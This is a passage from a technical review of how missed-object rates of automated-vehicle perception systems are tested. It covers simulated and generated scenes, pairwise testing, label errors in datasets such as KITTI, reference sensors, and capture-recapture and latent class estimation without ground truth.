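Newer methods work better, but a large gap remains. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructed scenes from a car's front camera, rendered them from the position of its front-left camera, and compared the detections with those on that camera's real images. Standard Gaussian splatting achieved a recall of 0.376, and the paper's own method 0.607. Even with the paper's method, the detector missed 39 per cent of the objects it had detected in the real images. This is a hard test, since the front camera never saw some of the areas to be rendered. The test also measures only false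 alarms, meaning objects that the detector missed in the rendered image but found in the real one. It cannot show whether real misses recur, because objects missed in the real images are left out of the comparison.

A company can also check a reconstruction by how the simulated car drives. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) replayed 50 clips of a car following another vehicle or responding to one that cut in. The car's path drifted from the real one by about as much with rendered sensor data as with recorded perception results. This supports using the renderer for those manoeuvres, but the test would not reveal a missed pedestrian if the miss did not affect the car's path.

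Generative world models can produce scenes that were never recorded. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, presented a model that produces matching camera and lidar data from a text description, a scene layout or an ordinary dashcam video. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. According to Waymo, the model stays realistic even when the simulated route differs greatly from the recorded one, where reconstruction methods break down. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. The examples therefore show that engineers can generate rare scenes, but not whether a detector would miss the same objects in reality.

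Researchers have started to measure this for other generators. *WorldLens* (2025) takes perception models trained on real data, runs them on generated videos and measures how far their performance falls. *Drive&Gen* (2025) compares how a driving model responds to a real scene and to a generated copy. But *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports that generated videos still contain subtle, systematic errors, and that earlier work rarely measured how these errors affect driving systems.

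The rarest scenes are the hardest to validate because there may be no real recordings of them. Testers have to check the generator on scenes that have been recorded and assume that it is equally accurate on the others. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this assumption, which they had not yet tested.

### Covering combinations with fewer tests

Even with a perfect simulator, testers could not try every combination of conditions. Combinatorial testing, which the 2019 edition of the SOTIF standard suggests, reduces the number by covering every pair of values at least once. Suppose a tester varies four factors with three values each. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs:

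| Test | Light | Weather | Clothing | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Light | Alone |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Dark | Beside a van |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Reflective strips | In a group |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Dark | In a group |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Reflective strips | Alone |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Light | Beside a van |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Reflective strips | Beside a van |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Light | In a group |
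| 9 | Night | Fog | Dark | Alone |

Each value occurs once with every value of every other factor. Night, for example, occurs once with each kind of weather, clothing and position. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but 15 tests can cover every pair of values.

If any two values together always cause a miss, one of the nine tests will reveal it. A miss that requires three values may go unnoticed, because the nine tests cover only a third of all triples. For example, no test combines night, rain and dark clothing. Each pair also occurs only once, so a detector that misses the pedestrian half the time under a particular pair could easily pass.

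The method also assumes that one value can represent a range. "Fog" might mean a visibility of 150 metres in the test, but the car will also drive when visibility is 120 or 180 metres. Hoss and colleagues warn that neural networks can react in extreme ways to slight changes in the input, such as a change in the weather. A detector that finds the pedestrian when visibility is 120 or 180 metres could still miss them at 150.

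Li and colleagues' results suggest that this matters more for individual scenes than for averages. To map a detector's limits for three weather factors with nine levels each, they measured an average of about 69 of the 729 combinations and estimated the rest, assuming that similar weather gives similar scores. For scores pooled over all images, only 23 of 9,120 predictions for weather settings between the grid points were wrong at fixed test budgets. When they predicted the limits for a single new image from similar images, they were right for only 78 per cent of weather conditions, or 82 per cent after four tests on the new image.

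The second task is harder, so brittleness does not explain the whole difference. The score for one image also changes in large steps. Missing one car in an image with three lowers F1 from 1 to 0.8. Still, a smooth average over thousands of images is weak evidence that the detector will find a particular pedestrian in untested weather.

### Keeping test data separate

A detector that was trained on the test recordings may score well only because it has memorised them. Splitting the data at random by frame does not prevent this, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Even separate drives can overlap if they use the same streets. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* reports that a network for mapping lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings scored 64.5 mAP on the usual nuScenes split, in which training and test locations overlap, and 26.6 on a split with separate locations.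 The effect is probably smaller for pedestrians, who move, but testers should still separate their data by place as well as by drive.

Artificial weather creates a similar risk. If developers use the same program to add fog to the training and test images, the detector may learn to detect objects in that program's fog but do worse in real fog.

A test set also loses value each time developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 400 pedestrians, and each version has a true miss rate of 5 per cent, with errors independent of the other versions' errors. On average a version misses 20 pedestrians, but the best of the 20 will typically miss only about 12. Developers who select that version would report a miss rate of 3 per cent for a detector that misses 5 per cent. Real versions tend to share errors, which makes the effect smaller, but developers who study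 the misses and correct them one by one adapt the detector to the test set even more directly.

The usual remedy is to keep a separate set for the final assessment and replace it after use. This is difficult for rare conditions, because a team with 30 foggy encounters may need all of them to find out what goes wrong, leaving none to measure whether the correction works on new cases. Test sets also become outdated as traffic changes, even if nobody uses them.

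### Changing the sensor or its position

Hoss and colleagues note that a recording is specific to the sensor that made it and to that sensor's mounting position. A new camera may have a different exposure or resolution. Testers can remove points from a lidar recording to imitate a sensor with fewer beams, but they cannot recover points that the original sensor never measured.

Neural reconstruction partly solves this by rendering a recorded scene from a new position. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, BEVFormer's detection agreement fell from 77 to 68 per cent when the viewpoint moved 1 metre sideways, and to 60 per cent at 2 metres. No real images existed from the new positions, so some of the drop may come from harder views rather than rendering errors.

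After a hardware change, testers can still reuse the scene descriptions and the known positions of road users, for instance to restage the most important encounters. They can also mount the old and new sensors on one car for a limited number of drives and check whether the detector misses the same objects with both. If the misses differ, miss rates from the old recordings no longer apply to the new hardware.

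## How is ground truth produced, and how do its errors distort the result?

Once testers have recordings of the conditions they care about, they need to know which objects were really there. The actual state of the scene is called the ground truth. Nobody has direct access to it, so testers compare the component's output with reference data, which come from people, software or other sensors and contain errors. Hoss and colleagues require only that the reference be closer to the truth than the component is. This may be enough to rank weak detectors, but when the detector is good, errors in the reference can be as common as the misses testers want to count.

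### Labelling the car's own recordings

Most public datasets get their ground truth from people who draw boxes around objects in recordings from the car's own sensors. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Once Detected, Never Lost* that experienced labellers start with frames where an object's shape is clear, then follow the object forwards and backwards into frames where little of it is visible.

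Labelling takes a lot of work. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, recorded an average of 44 seconds per box for pedestrians in camera images. An hour of driving, with two labelled frames a second and 20 objects in each, would need 144,000 boxes, which would take 1,760 hours at that rate. Software that carries boxes from one frame to the next reduces the work considerably.

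Human labellers also disagree about where the boxes belong. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) reports a small study in which three experienced labellers independently relabelled five lidar sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings. Their average precision for vehicles, measured against the official labels, was 86 per cent at an IoU threshold of 0.7 and 60 per cent at 0.8. When the comparison ignored height, the figures rose to 94 and 86 per cent, so most of the disagreement was about the boxes' vertical position, not whether a vehicle was there.

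Objects that the sensors failed to register are a more serious problem for a count of misses. According to Fan and colleagues, labellers normally leave out an object if the lidar received no points from it, even when it is certainly there. Like the nuScenes rule on minimum visibility, this excludes the most complete misses from a lidar test. Hoss and colleagues add that labels made from the sensor's own data provide no independent check of the sensor hardware or its mounting position. A camera that points too low, for example, cuts off the same pedestrians for the labeller as for the detector.

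### Labels from offline software

Offline software can work back from later frames to earlier ones, as labellers do. Fan and colleagues built a program for this called CTRL, which works in three steps:

1. A detector examines nine lidar frames at a time, some from before and some from after the moment it is labelling.
2. A tracker links the detections and extends each track in both directions, estimating the object's position wherever the detector lost it.
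3. A neural network examines all the lidar points along the track and corrects every box.

On the Waymo data, the detector alone left 2.05 per cent of about a million labelled vehicles without any overlapping box. The full program reduced the missed share to 0.48 per cent for vehicles and 0.53 per cent for pedestrians. Half of the objects it still missed had fewer than five lidar points. These figures understate the misses, because they include up to 200 boxes per frame, some with such low confidence that a tester would discard them.

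CTRL needed 46 seconds to process a 20-second sequence. On the five relabelled sequences, it scored 90 per cent and people scored 86, and Fan and colleagues conclude that it surpasses human accuracy. But CTRL was trained on labels that follow Waymo's rules, so part of its lead may come from imitating those labels closely. A comparison with human labels also can't show how many objects the people overlooked.

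More recent methods need no human 3D labels for training. *AmodalBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses general-purpose image models to find an object in the camera picture and generate a complete 3D model of it, then fits the model to the available lidar points. This helps estimate the full size of a partly hidden car. Labelling 700 nuScenes scenes took about 50 hours on four Nvidia B200 processors. The next table shows the share of human-labelled pedestrians for whom AmodalBox and OpenBox, a 2025 method from the same group, placed a box within 2 metres.

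| Lidar points on the pedestrian | 1–5 | 6–15 | 16–40 | More than 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all pedestrians | 46% | 33% | 12% | 9% |
| Found by AmodalBox | 15.6% | 63.0% | 96.3% | 98.6% |
| Found by OpenBox | 40.3% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 67.9% |

AmodalBox is excellent for pedestrians with at least 16 lidar points, but most have fewer, so it found only 48 per cent overall. Points are sparse on distant objects, but also on some nearby ones, probably because something partly hides them. Within 10 metres, detectors trained on AmodalBox's labels scored 65 mAP for objects with many points and 7 for objects with few. Lee and colleagues also report that in bad weather AmodalBox may confuse a vehicle's front and rear wheels and misplace the box.

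Some image-based software finds more objects but produces many false labels. In *IndoorCrowd* (2026), a study of people inside buildings, the segmentation model SAM3 found 88 to 98 per cent of the people, depending on the scene. In the most difficult scene, only 52 per cent of its detections matched a real person. The paper still recommends SAM3 as a starting point for human correction, since people can delete a false label more easily than notice a missing one.

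A simulator stores the position of every object, but the labels it supplies can still be incomplete. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in fog, labels a vehicle only if at least five simulated lidar points hit it. Its labels become much less complete beyond about 40 metres. The paper attributes this to the lidar's resolution rather than a labelling defect, but a camera test that used these labels would not count misses of the unlabelled vehicles.

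### References from other viewpoints

Testers can use additional equipment to record objects that the car's own sensors did not register.

| Source | Accuracy | Coverage and cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors on the car | Depends on the sensor and its calibration | Every test drive; needs extra hardware | Whatever is hidden from the car |
| Satellite positioning on the target | A few centimetres under open sky | Works at any distance; one device per road user | Everyone without a device; poor signal near buildings and trees and in tunnels |
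| Roadside sensors | Depends on distance and calibration | One site, for months if necessary; costly to install | Everything outside the site or hidden from the mast |
| Drone | About 4 cm per pixel in the example below | A short stretch of road; limited flying time | Areas under trees and bridges |
| Helicopter | Depends on camera and altitude | Can follow a car over long distances; expensive | Areas under trees and bridges |

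A high-resolution lidar on the roof is a good reference for a cheap driver-assistance camera. But Hoss and colleagues point out that automated vehicles often already carry the best sensors available, which leaves nothing better to compare them with. Satellite positioning still works in that case, as well as in fog or behind a lorry. Centimetre accuracy requires real-time kinematic positioning, which uses a correction signal, and motion sensors help to bridge short gaps in reception. A pedestrian can carry the equipment in a backpack, although this changes how the person looks to the sensors under test.

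Drone video shows road users who are hidden behind one another at street level. If the image is 3,840 pixels wide and covers 150 metres of road, each pixel covers about 4 centimetres, and a pedestrian half a metre wide is about 13 pixels across. People can also check the resulting object list more easily against the video than against a satellite signal. But strong wind, heavy rain and fog keep most drones on the ground, so this reference is often unavailable in the conditions that most need testing.

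Roadside systems need checking too. The operators of Providentia, a sensor installation on a German motorway, checked theirs with a helicopter. Hoss calls such a check a "reference of the reference".

### Alignment in time and space

A reference from another device must describe the same moment as the component's output and use the same coordinates. If misalignment puts a car's reference position too far from its detected position to match, the correctly detected car counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

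If the clocks of the car and the reference differ by 0.05 seconds, an oncoming vehicle with a closing speed of 60 metres a second appears 3 metres from its reference position, which is too far for a 2-metre matching rule. Angular errors matter more at long range. Rotating the reference by half a degree shifts an object by 0.17 metres at 20 metres and by 0.87 metres at 100. At 100 metres, a box around a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide would no longer overlap the reference box, and a tester could mistake the calibration error for a limit on the detector's range.

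Timing errors can occur even when the reference comes from the car's own lidar. A rotating lidar typically takes 0.1 seconds per turn, and a car at 30 metres a second covers 3 metres in that time. Labellers fit each box to the points they see, but the dataset gives all the boxes in a frame the same timestamp. In *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) estimated a plausible path for each vehicle, moved every lidar point to where it would have been at that timestamp, and fitted the boxes again.

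In ten sequences from each of three datasets, the original boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place, mostly along the direction of travel. The error grew with speed but was as large for nearby vehicles as for distant ones. The Argoverse 2 sequences were chosen for having the fastest traffic, so the typical error in that dataset is probably smaller.

Justo Miro and colleagues then moved the Argoverse 2 labels by random errors of the size they had estimated. One detector's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0 per cent, although its output had not changed. This 4.5-point drop was larger than the 2.3-point lead the detector had held over the previous best.

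Labels for one sensor need similar care when testers transfer them to another. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) describes an earlier project in which people labelled every twentieth lidar frame and software filled in the rest along straight lines. With a lidar that turns ten times a second, the labels would be two seconds apart. If a car brakes at a constant 4 m/s² throughout, the straight-line estimate is wrong by

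$$\frac{a\,T^2}{8} = \frac{4 \times 2^2}{8} = 2 \text{ metres}$$

halfway between them. The 2026 paper instead fits a continuous path to each vehicle and calculates its position at the moment the radar beam crosses it.

Testers can check for alignment errors using the objects that do match. If the distance between reported and reference positions grows with speed, the timing is probably wrong. If it grows with range, an angular error is a more likely cause.

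### How complete are the labels in driving datasets?

In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues audited the pedestrian labels in 1,497 KITTI images. Workers searched each image repeatedly and marked every person they could find. Other workers then gave at least 22 short answers for each box, which established whether it showed a real person and what that person was doing.

The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The audit added 228 who were at least 25 pixels high and had no box. It found another 156 whose original box had an IoU below 0.5 with the correct box. These figures leave out the "don't care" regions, which KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled. Under other rules for size, certainty and ignored regions, the number of missing pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683.

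*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all object classes and to three more datasets, including Cityscapes, which also shows street scenes. At least 11 people judged the class of each object. Experts then searched 600 random KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images for objects missing from either the old or the new labels.

| | KITTI | Cityscapes |
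|---|---|---|
| Visible objects missing from the original labels | 41.5% | 11.1% |
| Visible objects missing from the new labels | 11.6% | 3.8% |
| Clear objects at least 40 pixels high: missing* | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| The same objects: badly placed box* | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| The same objects: wrong class* | 1.2% | 0.1% |

*As a share of the number of original labels.

The 41.5 per cent includes objects in KITTI's "don't care" regions, so it overstates the labellers' mistakes. Labels for large, clear objects are much better, but an error rate of 2 or 3 per cent is still too high for measuring a detector that misses one object in 1,000. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 KITTI images and added 430 missing boxes, of which 425 were cars, mostly distant, heavily hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

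Penquitt and colleagues also compared detectors' average precision on the old and new labels:

| Detector | KITTI, original | KITTI, new | Cityscapes, original | Cityscapes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5% | 27.3% | 38.2% | 42.5% |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7% | 26.7% | 38.1% | 44.4% |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2% | 39.4% | 34.2% | 43.8% |

The ranking of detectors is reportedly largely stable across the four datasets, but it reverses on KITTI. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, goes from last of the three with the original labels to first with the corrected ones, probably because some of its apparent false alarms were real objects without a label. RT-DETR and YOLOv8 had been trained on the original labels and may have learned to ignore the kinds of object that the labellers had left out. A tester who used the original labels as the reference would not have noticed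 these errors.

### When the reference misses the same cars

Suppose 1,000 cars pass a test vehicle. The detector misses 20 of them, and the reference misses 10, including eight that the detector also misses.

| | Detector reports the car | Detector misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reference | 978 | 12 | 990 |
| Not in the reference | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The tester can see only the first row and the two reports in the second row, which look like false alarms. The measured miss share is therefore 12 of 990, or 1.2 per cent, while the true share is 20 of 1,000, or 2.0 per cent. The reference has half as many errors as the detector, so it meets the requirement of being closer to the truth, but the measurement still leaves out 40 per cent of the detector's misses.

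In general, if m is the detector's true miss share, r the reference's, and b the share of objects that both miss,

$$\text{measured miss share} = \frac{m - b}{1 - r}$$

If the detector and the reference fail independently, b equals m × r and the measured share is exactly m. A reference that missed 100 of the 1,000 cars at random would hide about two of the detector's 20 misses. The tester would count 18 misses among 900 cars and arrive at the correct 2.0 per cent. A mediocre reference with independent errors can therefore be better for estimating a miss rate than an accurate one that tends to miss the same cars as the detector, although having fewer cars makes the estimate less precise.

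### When a label marks nothing

False labels make the detector appear to miss more objects than it does. Suppose one label in 1,000 marks an object that isn't there, and the detector misses one real object in 100,000. In a million labels, about 1,000 are false and about 10 mark objects that the detector missed. If the detector correctly reports nothing at the false labels, the test counts about 1,010 misses, of which 99 per cent are label errors. The measured share of missed objects is then about 100 times the true share.

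Automatic labels can have error rates much higher than one in 1,000. About 5 per cent of AmodalBox's pedestrian labels matched no human label, though some of these may be people the human labellers missed. The program also labelled a car's reflection in a glass surface, and when it misclassified a moving truck as parked, it left a box where the truck no longer was. In FogDrive, the vehicle filled less than 10 per cent of its box in 765 of 13,319 cases. Hoss and colleagues warn that reference errors too rare to matter in a small trial become relevant over the distances that a safety argument needs.

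A manual review of the apparent misses corrects this distortion, because they include every empty label that the detector leaves unmatched. Reviewing 1,010 cases at two minutes each takes about 34 hours. But the reviewers need to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm one empty label in 100, they add 10 false misses to the 10 real ones and double the result. They may also reject a real miss because the recording is too dark for them to see the pedestrian either. In the 2025 KITTI audit, the cheapest form of review was a single question about whether a box showed a pedestrian, and it introduced several hundred new errors.

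The same review would not find the eight cars that both the detector and the reference missed, since they appear on neither list. Reviewers would confirm the 12 apparent misses. If they also checked the two apparent false alarms, they could add two cars to the reference, but the result would be 12 misses among 992 cars, still 1.2 per cent.

The KITTI audits show how much such reviews can overlook. In the 2025 study, the careful relabelling found 330 pedestrians whose original labels were missing or badly placed. Reviewing the detections of the network Cascade R-CNN could recover at most 260 of them, and reviewing those of YOLOX at most 186. When the researchers counted people of any size, up to 66 per cent of the errors went unnoticed.

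Reviewers can find more label errors by including detections with very low confidence, but this quickly becomes impractical. In their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues tested methods that suggest possible label errors. On KITTI, the best method sorted unmatched detections by confidence. At its best setting, it found 62 per cent of the errors, and 57 per cent of its suggestions were correct. Checking every unmatched detection would have found nearly all the errors, but fewer than 2 per cent of the suggestions would have been correct.

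To estimate how many objects both the detector and the reference miss, testers need to relabel a random sample of complete scenes, including scenes where nothing looks wrong, using a different source of information. In the example with 1,000 cars, a second search of the same images might miss the same eight cars, whereas a drone video could show them.

### Making the reference fail independently

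Using a different sensor for the reference helps, but conditions that affect both systems can still make them miss the same objects. Suppose half of 1,000 cars pass in clear weather, when neither the detector nor the reference misses any. In fog, the detector misses 40 per cent of the other 500 and the reference misses 20 per cent, independently of each other, so both miss the same 40 cars. The tester counts 160 misses among the 900 cars in the reference, or 17.8 per cent, although the true figure is 20 per cent. The fog data alone give 160 of 400, which is the correct 40 per cent. Testers should therefore calculate the miss share separately for each condition that affects both systems, then weight each share by the true number of objects in that condition. This works only for conditions they have identified.

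Software can create the same dependence. Two neural networks trained on the same incomplete labels may miss the same objects, even if one runs offline and the other in a car. Using the detector under test to suggest boxes to human labellers is also risky, because people tend to accept suggestions. In the 2026 study, workers who saw a proposed class for a kitchen object chose that class more often than workers who did not see it, by an average of 17 percentage points. The difference was 6 points for Cityscapes, and there was no such bias for KITTI. The experiment tested how workers classified objects, not whether they noticed them, but labellers who start from a detector's boxes could similarly accept that a stretch of road without boxes is empty.

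The suitable reference depends on the purpose of the test. For testing software on a fixed set of recordings, Hoss and colleagues suggest human labels, because the question is what the software could have inferred from the available data. To test the whole sensor system, testers need equipment that can detect what the sensors failed to record. They can check this equipment on a test track, where they placed every mannequin and know its position. If the roof lidar and the camera both miss a mannequin in fog, the lidar is not a safe reference for that camera in foggy traffic.

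## Can missed objects be counted without ground truth?

Reference data are expensive and can miss the same objects as the component, so researchers have tried to estimate miss rates from the car's own sensors, without treating any sensor as correct. They count how often the sensors agree and disagree, and infer from this how many objects no sensor reported. The estimate depends heavily on what they assume about sensors missing the same objects.

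### What two overlapping lists reveal

The simplest method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and estimates how many live in the lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate the total number of patients from the overlap between two registers.

Suppose sensor A reports 950 objects along a route, sensor B reports 900, and 870 appear on both lists. A therefore found 96.7 per cent of B's objects. If A is equally good at finding the objects that B missed, its 950 objects are 96.7 per cent of the total, which is

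$$N = \frac{950 \times 900}{870} \approx 983$$

The two sensors together reported 980 different objects, which leaves about three objects that neither sensor reported. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of case reports, uses a variant of this formula for small samples and adds a 95 per cent confidence interval. For the two sensors, this variant gives 983 ± 3.5 objects.

Now suppose the route really contained 1,000 objects, 20 of which lay in a blind spot that the sensors share.

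| | Estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by A | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Missed by B | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Missed by both | 0.3% | 2.0% |

The estimates for the single sensors are somewhat too low, but the estimate for the pair is too low by a factor of seven. The confidence interval does not reflect this error, because it accounts only for the random variation expected if the sensors fail independently.

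*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists independence as one of four assumptions behind the method. The two sources must also cover the same population, their entries must be linked reliably, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source. The last assumption fails on any road, since nearby objects are easier to detect than distant ones. Suppose two sensors each find 99 per cent of 800 near objects and 60 per cent of 200 distant ones, independently within each group. Both sensors miss the same 32 objects, but a calculation that pools the two groups gives about four. Separate calculations for near and distant objects give the correct total.

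False detections have the opposite effect. If sensor B in the first example also reports 20 ghosts, its list grows to 920 entries and the estimated total rises to 1,005. This is close to the true 1,000 only because the 20 ghosts happen to offset 20 missed objects. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links between mathematical proofs, gives the exact error when one list is complete and correct. The estimate then equals the true total divided by the other list's precision, so a precision of 80 per cent makes it 25 per cent too high.

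Two lists alone are not enough to tell whether their errors are related. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three sources. It suggests that French hospital data and disease registers overlap too much, because the practitioners who code a diagnosis are often the ones who notify the register.

### A model in which the truth is unknown

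Berk and colleagues developed a method that allows for false alarms and can use more than two sensors. As in their formula for the miss rate, they consider a limited region around the car that either contains an object or doesn't at each time step. The object's presence is a latent (unobserved) variable. With n sensors, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of detections, including the one with no detections.

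Let p be the probability that an object is present, and let yᵢ be 1 if sensor i reports one and 0 if it doesn't. PFAᵢ is the sensor's probability of a false alarm in an empty region. If the sensors err independently, the probability of a pattern y is

$$\Pr(y) = p\prod_i \text{POD}_i^{\,y_i}(1-\text{POD}_i)^{1-y_i} + (1-p)\prod_i \text{PFA}_i^{\,y_i}(1-\text{PFA}_i)^{1-y_i}$$

The first term covers steps with an object and the second covers empty ones. For example, take 10,000 time steps, 1,000 of them with an object. The camera has a POD of 0.90, the lidar 0.95 and the radar 0.80, and each has a false-alarm probability of 0.01. The expected counts are:

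| Sensors that report an object | Steps with an object | Empty steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 684 | 0 | 684 |
| Camera and lidar | 171 | 1 | 172 |
| Camera and radar | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Lidar and radar | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Camera only | 9 | 88 | 97 |
| Lidar only | 19 | 88 | 107 |
| Radar only | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| None | 1 | 8,733 | 8,734 |

The tester sees only the totals and has to work out the other two columns. When the lidar and radar both report an object, the object is almost certainly there. The camera reports nothing in 77 of the 761 steps where this happens, so its estimated miss probability is about 10 per cent.

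Berk and colleagues use Bayesian estimation to combine all such comparisons. They start with a range of plausible values for each unknown, then give more weight to combinations of values that predict the observed counts well. This produces a probability distribution for each sensor's POD and false-alarm probability, which shows the tester how uncertain the estimates are.

### How many sensors are enough?

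A tester can determine the unknowns only if the data contain at least as many independent proportions as there are unknowns. Three sensors give eight detection patterns, whose shares must add up to one, so seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: three PODs, three false-alarm probabilities and p. Two sensors give only three independent proportions, which is too few for their five unknowns.

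*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a method that needs only two tests. It evaluates medical tests when no available test is always right, and the mathematics is the same, with a disease in place of the object. If each test has the same error rates in two populations, but the disease is more common in one of them, there are six proportions and six unknowns.

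They applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 results from a school district and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. The agreement is good, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study, so the check was not fully independent.

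A tester with two sensors could use motorway and city recordings as the two populations. However, each sensor would need the same POD in both, which is unlikely if parked cars hide many of the city's pedestrians.

Even with enough data, two solutions fit equally well, because swapping "object" and "no object" and adjusting the error rates to match leaves the predicted counts unchanged. Testers can rule out the swapped solution by assuming that each sensor reports an object more often when one is present than when none is.

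### A blind spot that leaves no trace

Suppose that in the three-sensor example, 50 of the steps that look empty contain a pedestrian whom dense fog hides from all three sensors. The totals in the last column and the estimates stay the same. But there are now 1,050 steps with an object, so the camera's true POD is 900 in 1,050, or 86 per cent instead of 90. All three sensors miss the object in 51 steps, but the model's estimate is still one.

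More driving would not correct this error, because both explanations predict the same counts. A fourth sensor would help only if it could detect some of the pedestrians in the fog. Berk and colleagues add parameters for related errors to their model, but three sensors leave no spare proportions for estimating them. More sensors provide extra proportions, but the tester must still choose which kinds of dependence to allow.

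Medical statisticians have measured the effect of wrongly assuming that tests are independent. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients and five tests 1,000 times. In one set of simulations, four similar blood tests tended to miss the same infected patients, while the fifth test, a laboratory culture, was independent. The researchers fitted a model that assumed all five were independent. Its 95 per cent intervals for the blood tests' detection probability contained the true value only about 80 per cent of the time. Its intervals for the culture's specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, contained the true value 8 per cent of the time.

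The culture, whose errors were independent, therefore got the worst estimate. When it alone detected an infection that the four blood tests had missed, the model tended to classify the result as a false alarm. Similarly, if a car's several cameras all miss a pedestrian in a dark coat and its lidar detects the pedestrian, the model may count the lidar's correct detection as a false alarm.

Keddie and colleagues reanalysed test results from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, and found that their estimate of how many infections the culture detected depended on how they assumed the tests were related. The estimate was 61 per cent if all tests were independent, 74 per cent if the blood tests were related only among uninfected patients, and 67 per cent if they were related in both groups. Even so, wrongly assuming independence was less harmful in the simulations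 than treating the imperfect culture as a perfect reference. They recommend allowing for dependence even when it may be absent, because doing so reduces precision only slightly for most tests.

Statistical checks of model fit do not reliably show which sensors' errors are related. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested two common checks in 504 simulated situations. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe such checks as unreliable for this purpose. They also tried including every possible pair of related tests and shrinking the unimportant links towards zero. This worked reasonably well when tests were related only among the sick or only among the healthy, but the calculations often failed to converge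 when the relations were more complex. Sensors on a car could easily have these more complex relations, because rain can cause both shared misses and shared ghosts.

### Tests on simulated and real sensors

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, tested the method on synthetic data with known ground truth. The method recovered the correct reliabilities when the model of the sensors' errors and dependences was adequate. They say the main challenge is checking that model without a reference.

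Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, used real data to compare reliability estimates made with and without ground truth. They matched the object lists of five sensors on a car, in an area that all five covered, and estimated each sensor's reliability without labels. They then calculated the reliabilities again from a reference based on a high-resolution lidar and human labelling. The two sets of values did not match exactly but were of the same order of magnitude.

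That is a weak result for a detection probability, because PODs of 0.90 and 0.99 are of the same order of magnitude even though the first sensor misses ten times as many objects. The comparison also can't reveal objects that the reference lidar and all five sensors missed.

Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, built a complete pipeline and ran it on object data derived from the Waymo dataset. The pipeline converts each sensor's object list into a yes-or-no entry for the area, then applies the statistical model. Their estimates were close but not robust to changes in the pipeline's parameters. This is a serious problem in practice, because a tester without ground truth cannot tell which settings give close estimates.

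A more recent application uses production cars, although it concerns lane markings rather than objects. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied whether lane-keeping systems tell the driver when they can't detect the lane. Their model combined the status on the car's display, the confidence of a separate windscreen camera and the driver's steering, recorded over about ten hours of mostly difficult driving. They estimated that the display reported only 47 per cent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive (95 per cent interval, 34 to 62 per cent).

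Three signals are too few to estimate how strongly the errors of the display and the separate camera are related, so Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation with assumed values. The estimate fell to between 39 and 45 per cent, and for Honda from 79 to as low as 58 per cent. If the two systems fail together, the display is less complete than the main result suggests.

The third signal contributed little. Taking the separate camera as the reference gives 45 per cent, almost the same as the full model. The steering mostly followed bends in the road, and many of the seconds with low camera confidence were also in sharp bends. These two signals may therefore be related for a reason unrelated to worn markings. The repeated calculations did not vary that relation. Yang and colleagues leave a comparison with human labels to future work.

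### Checks on a detector's own output

Some checks look for contradictions in the object list instead of estimating a rate. The comparison of successive frames described earlier, known as a temporal consistency check, looks for gaps in a track. Engineers can write it as a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

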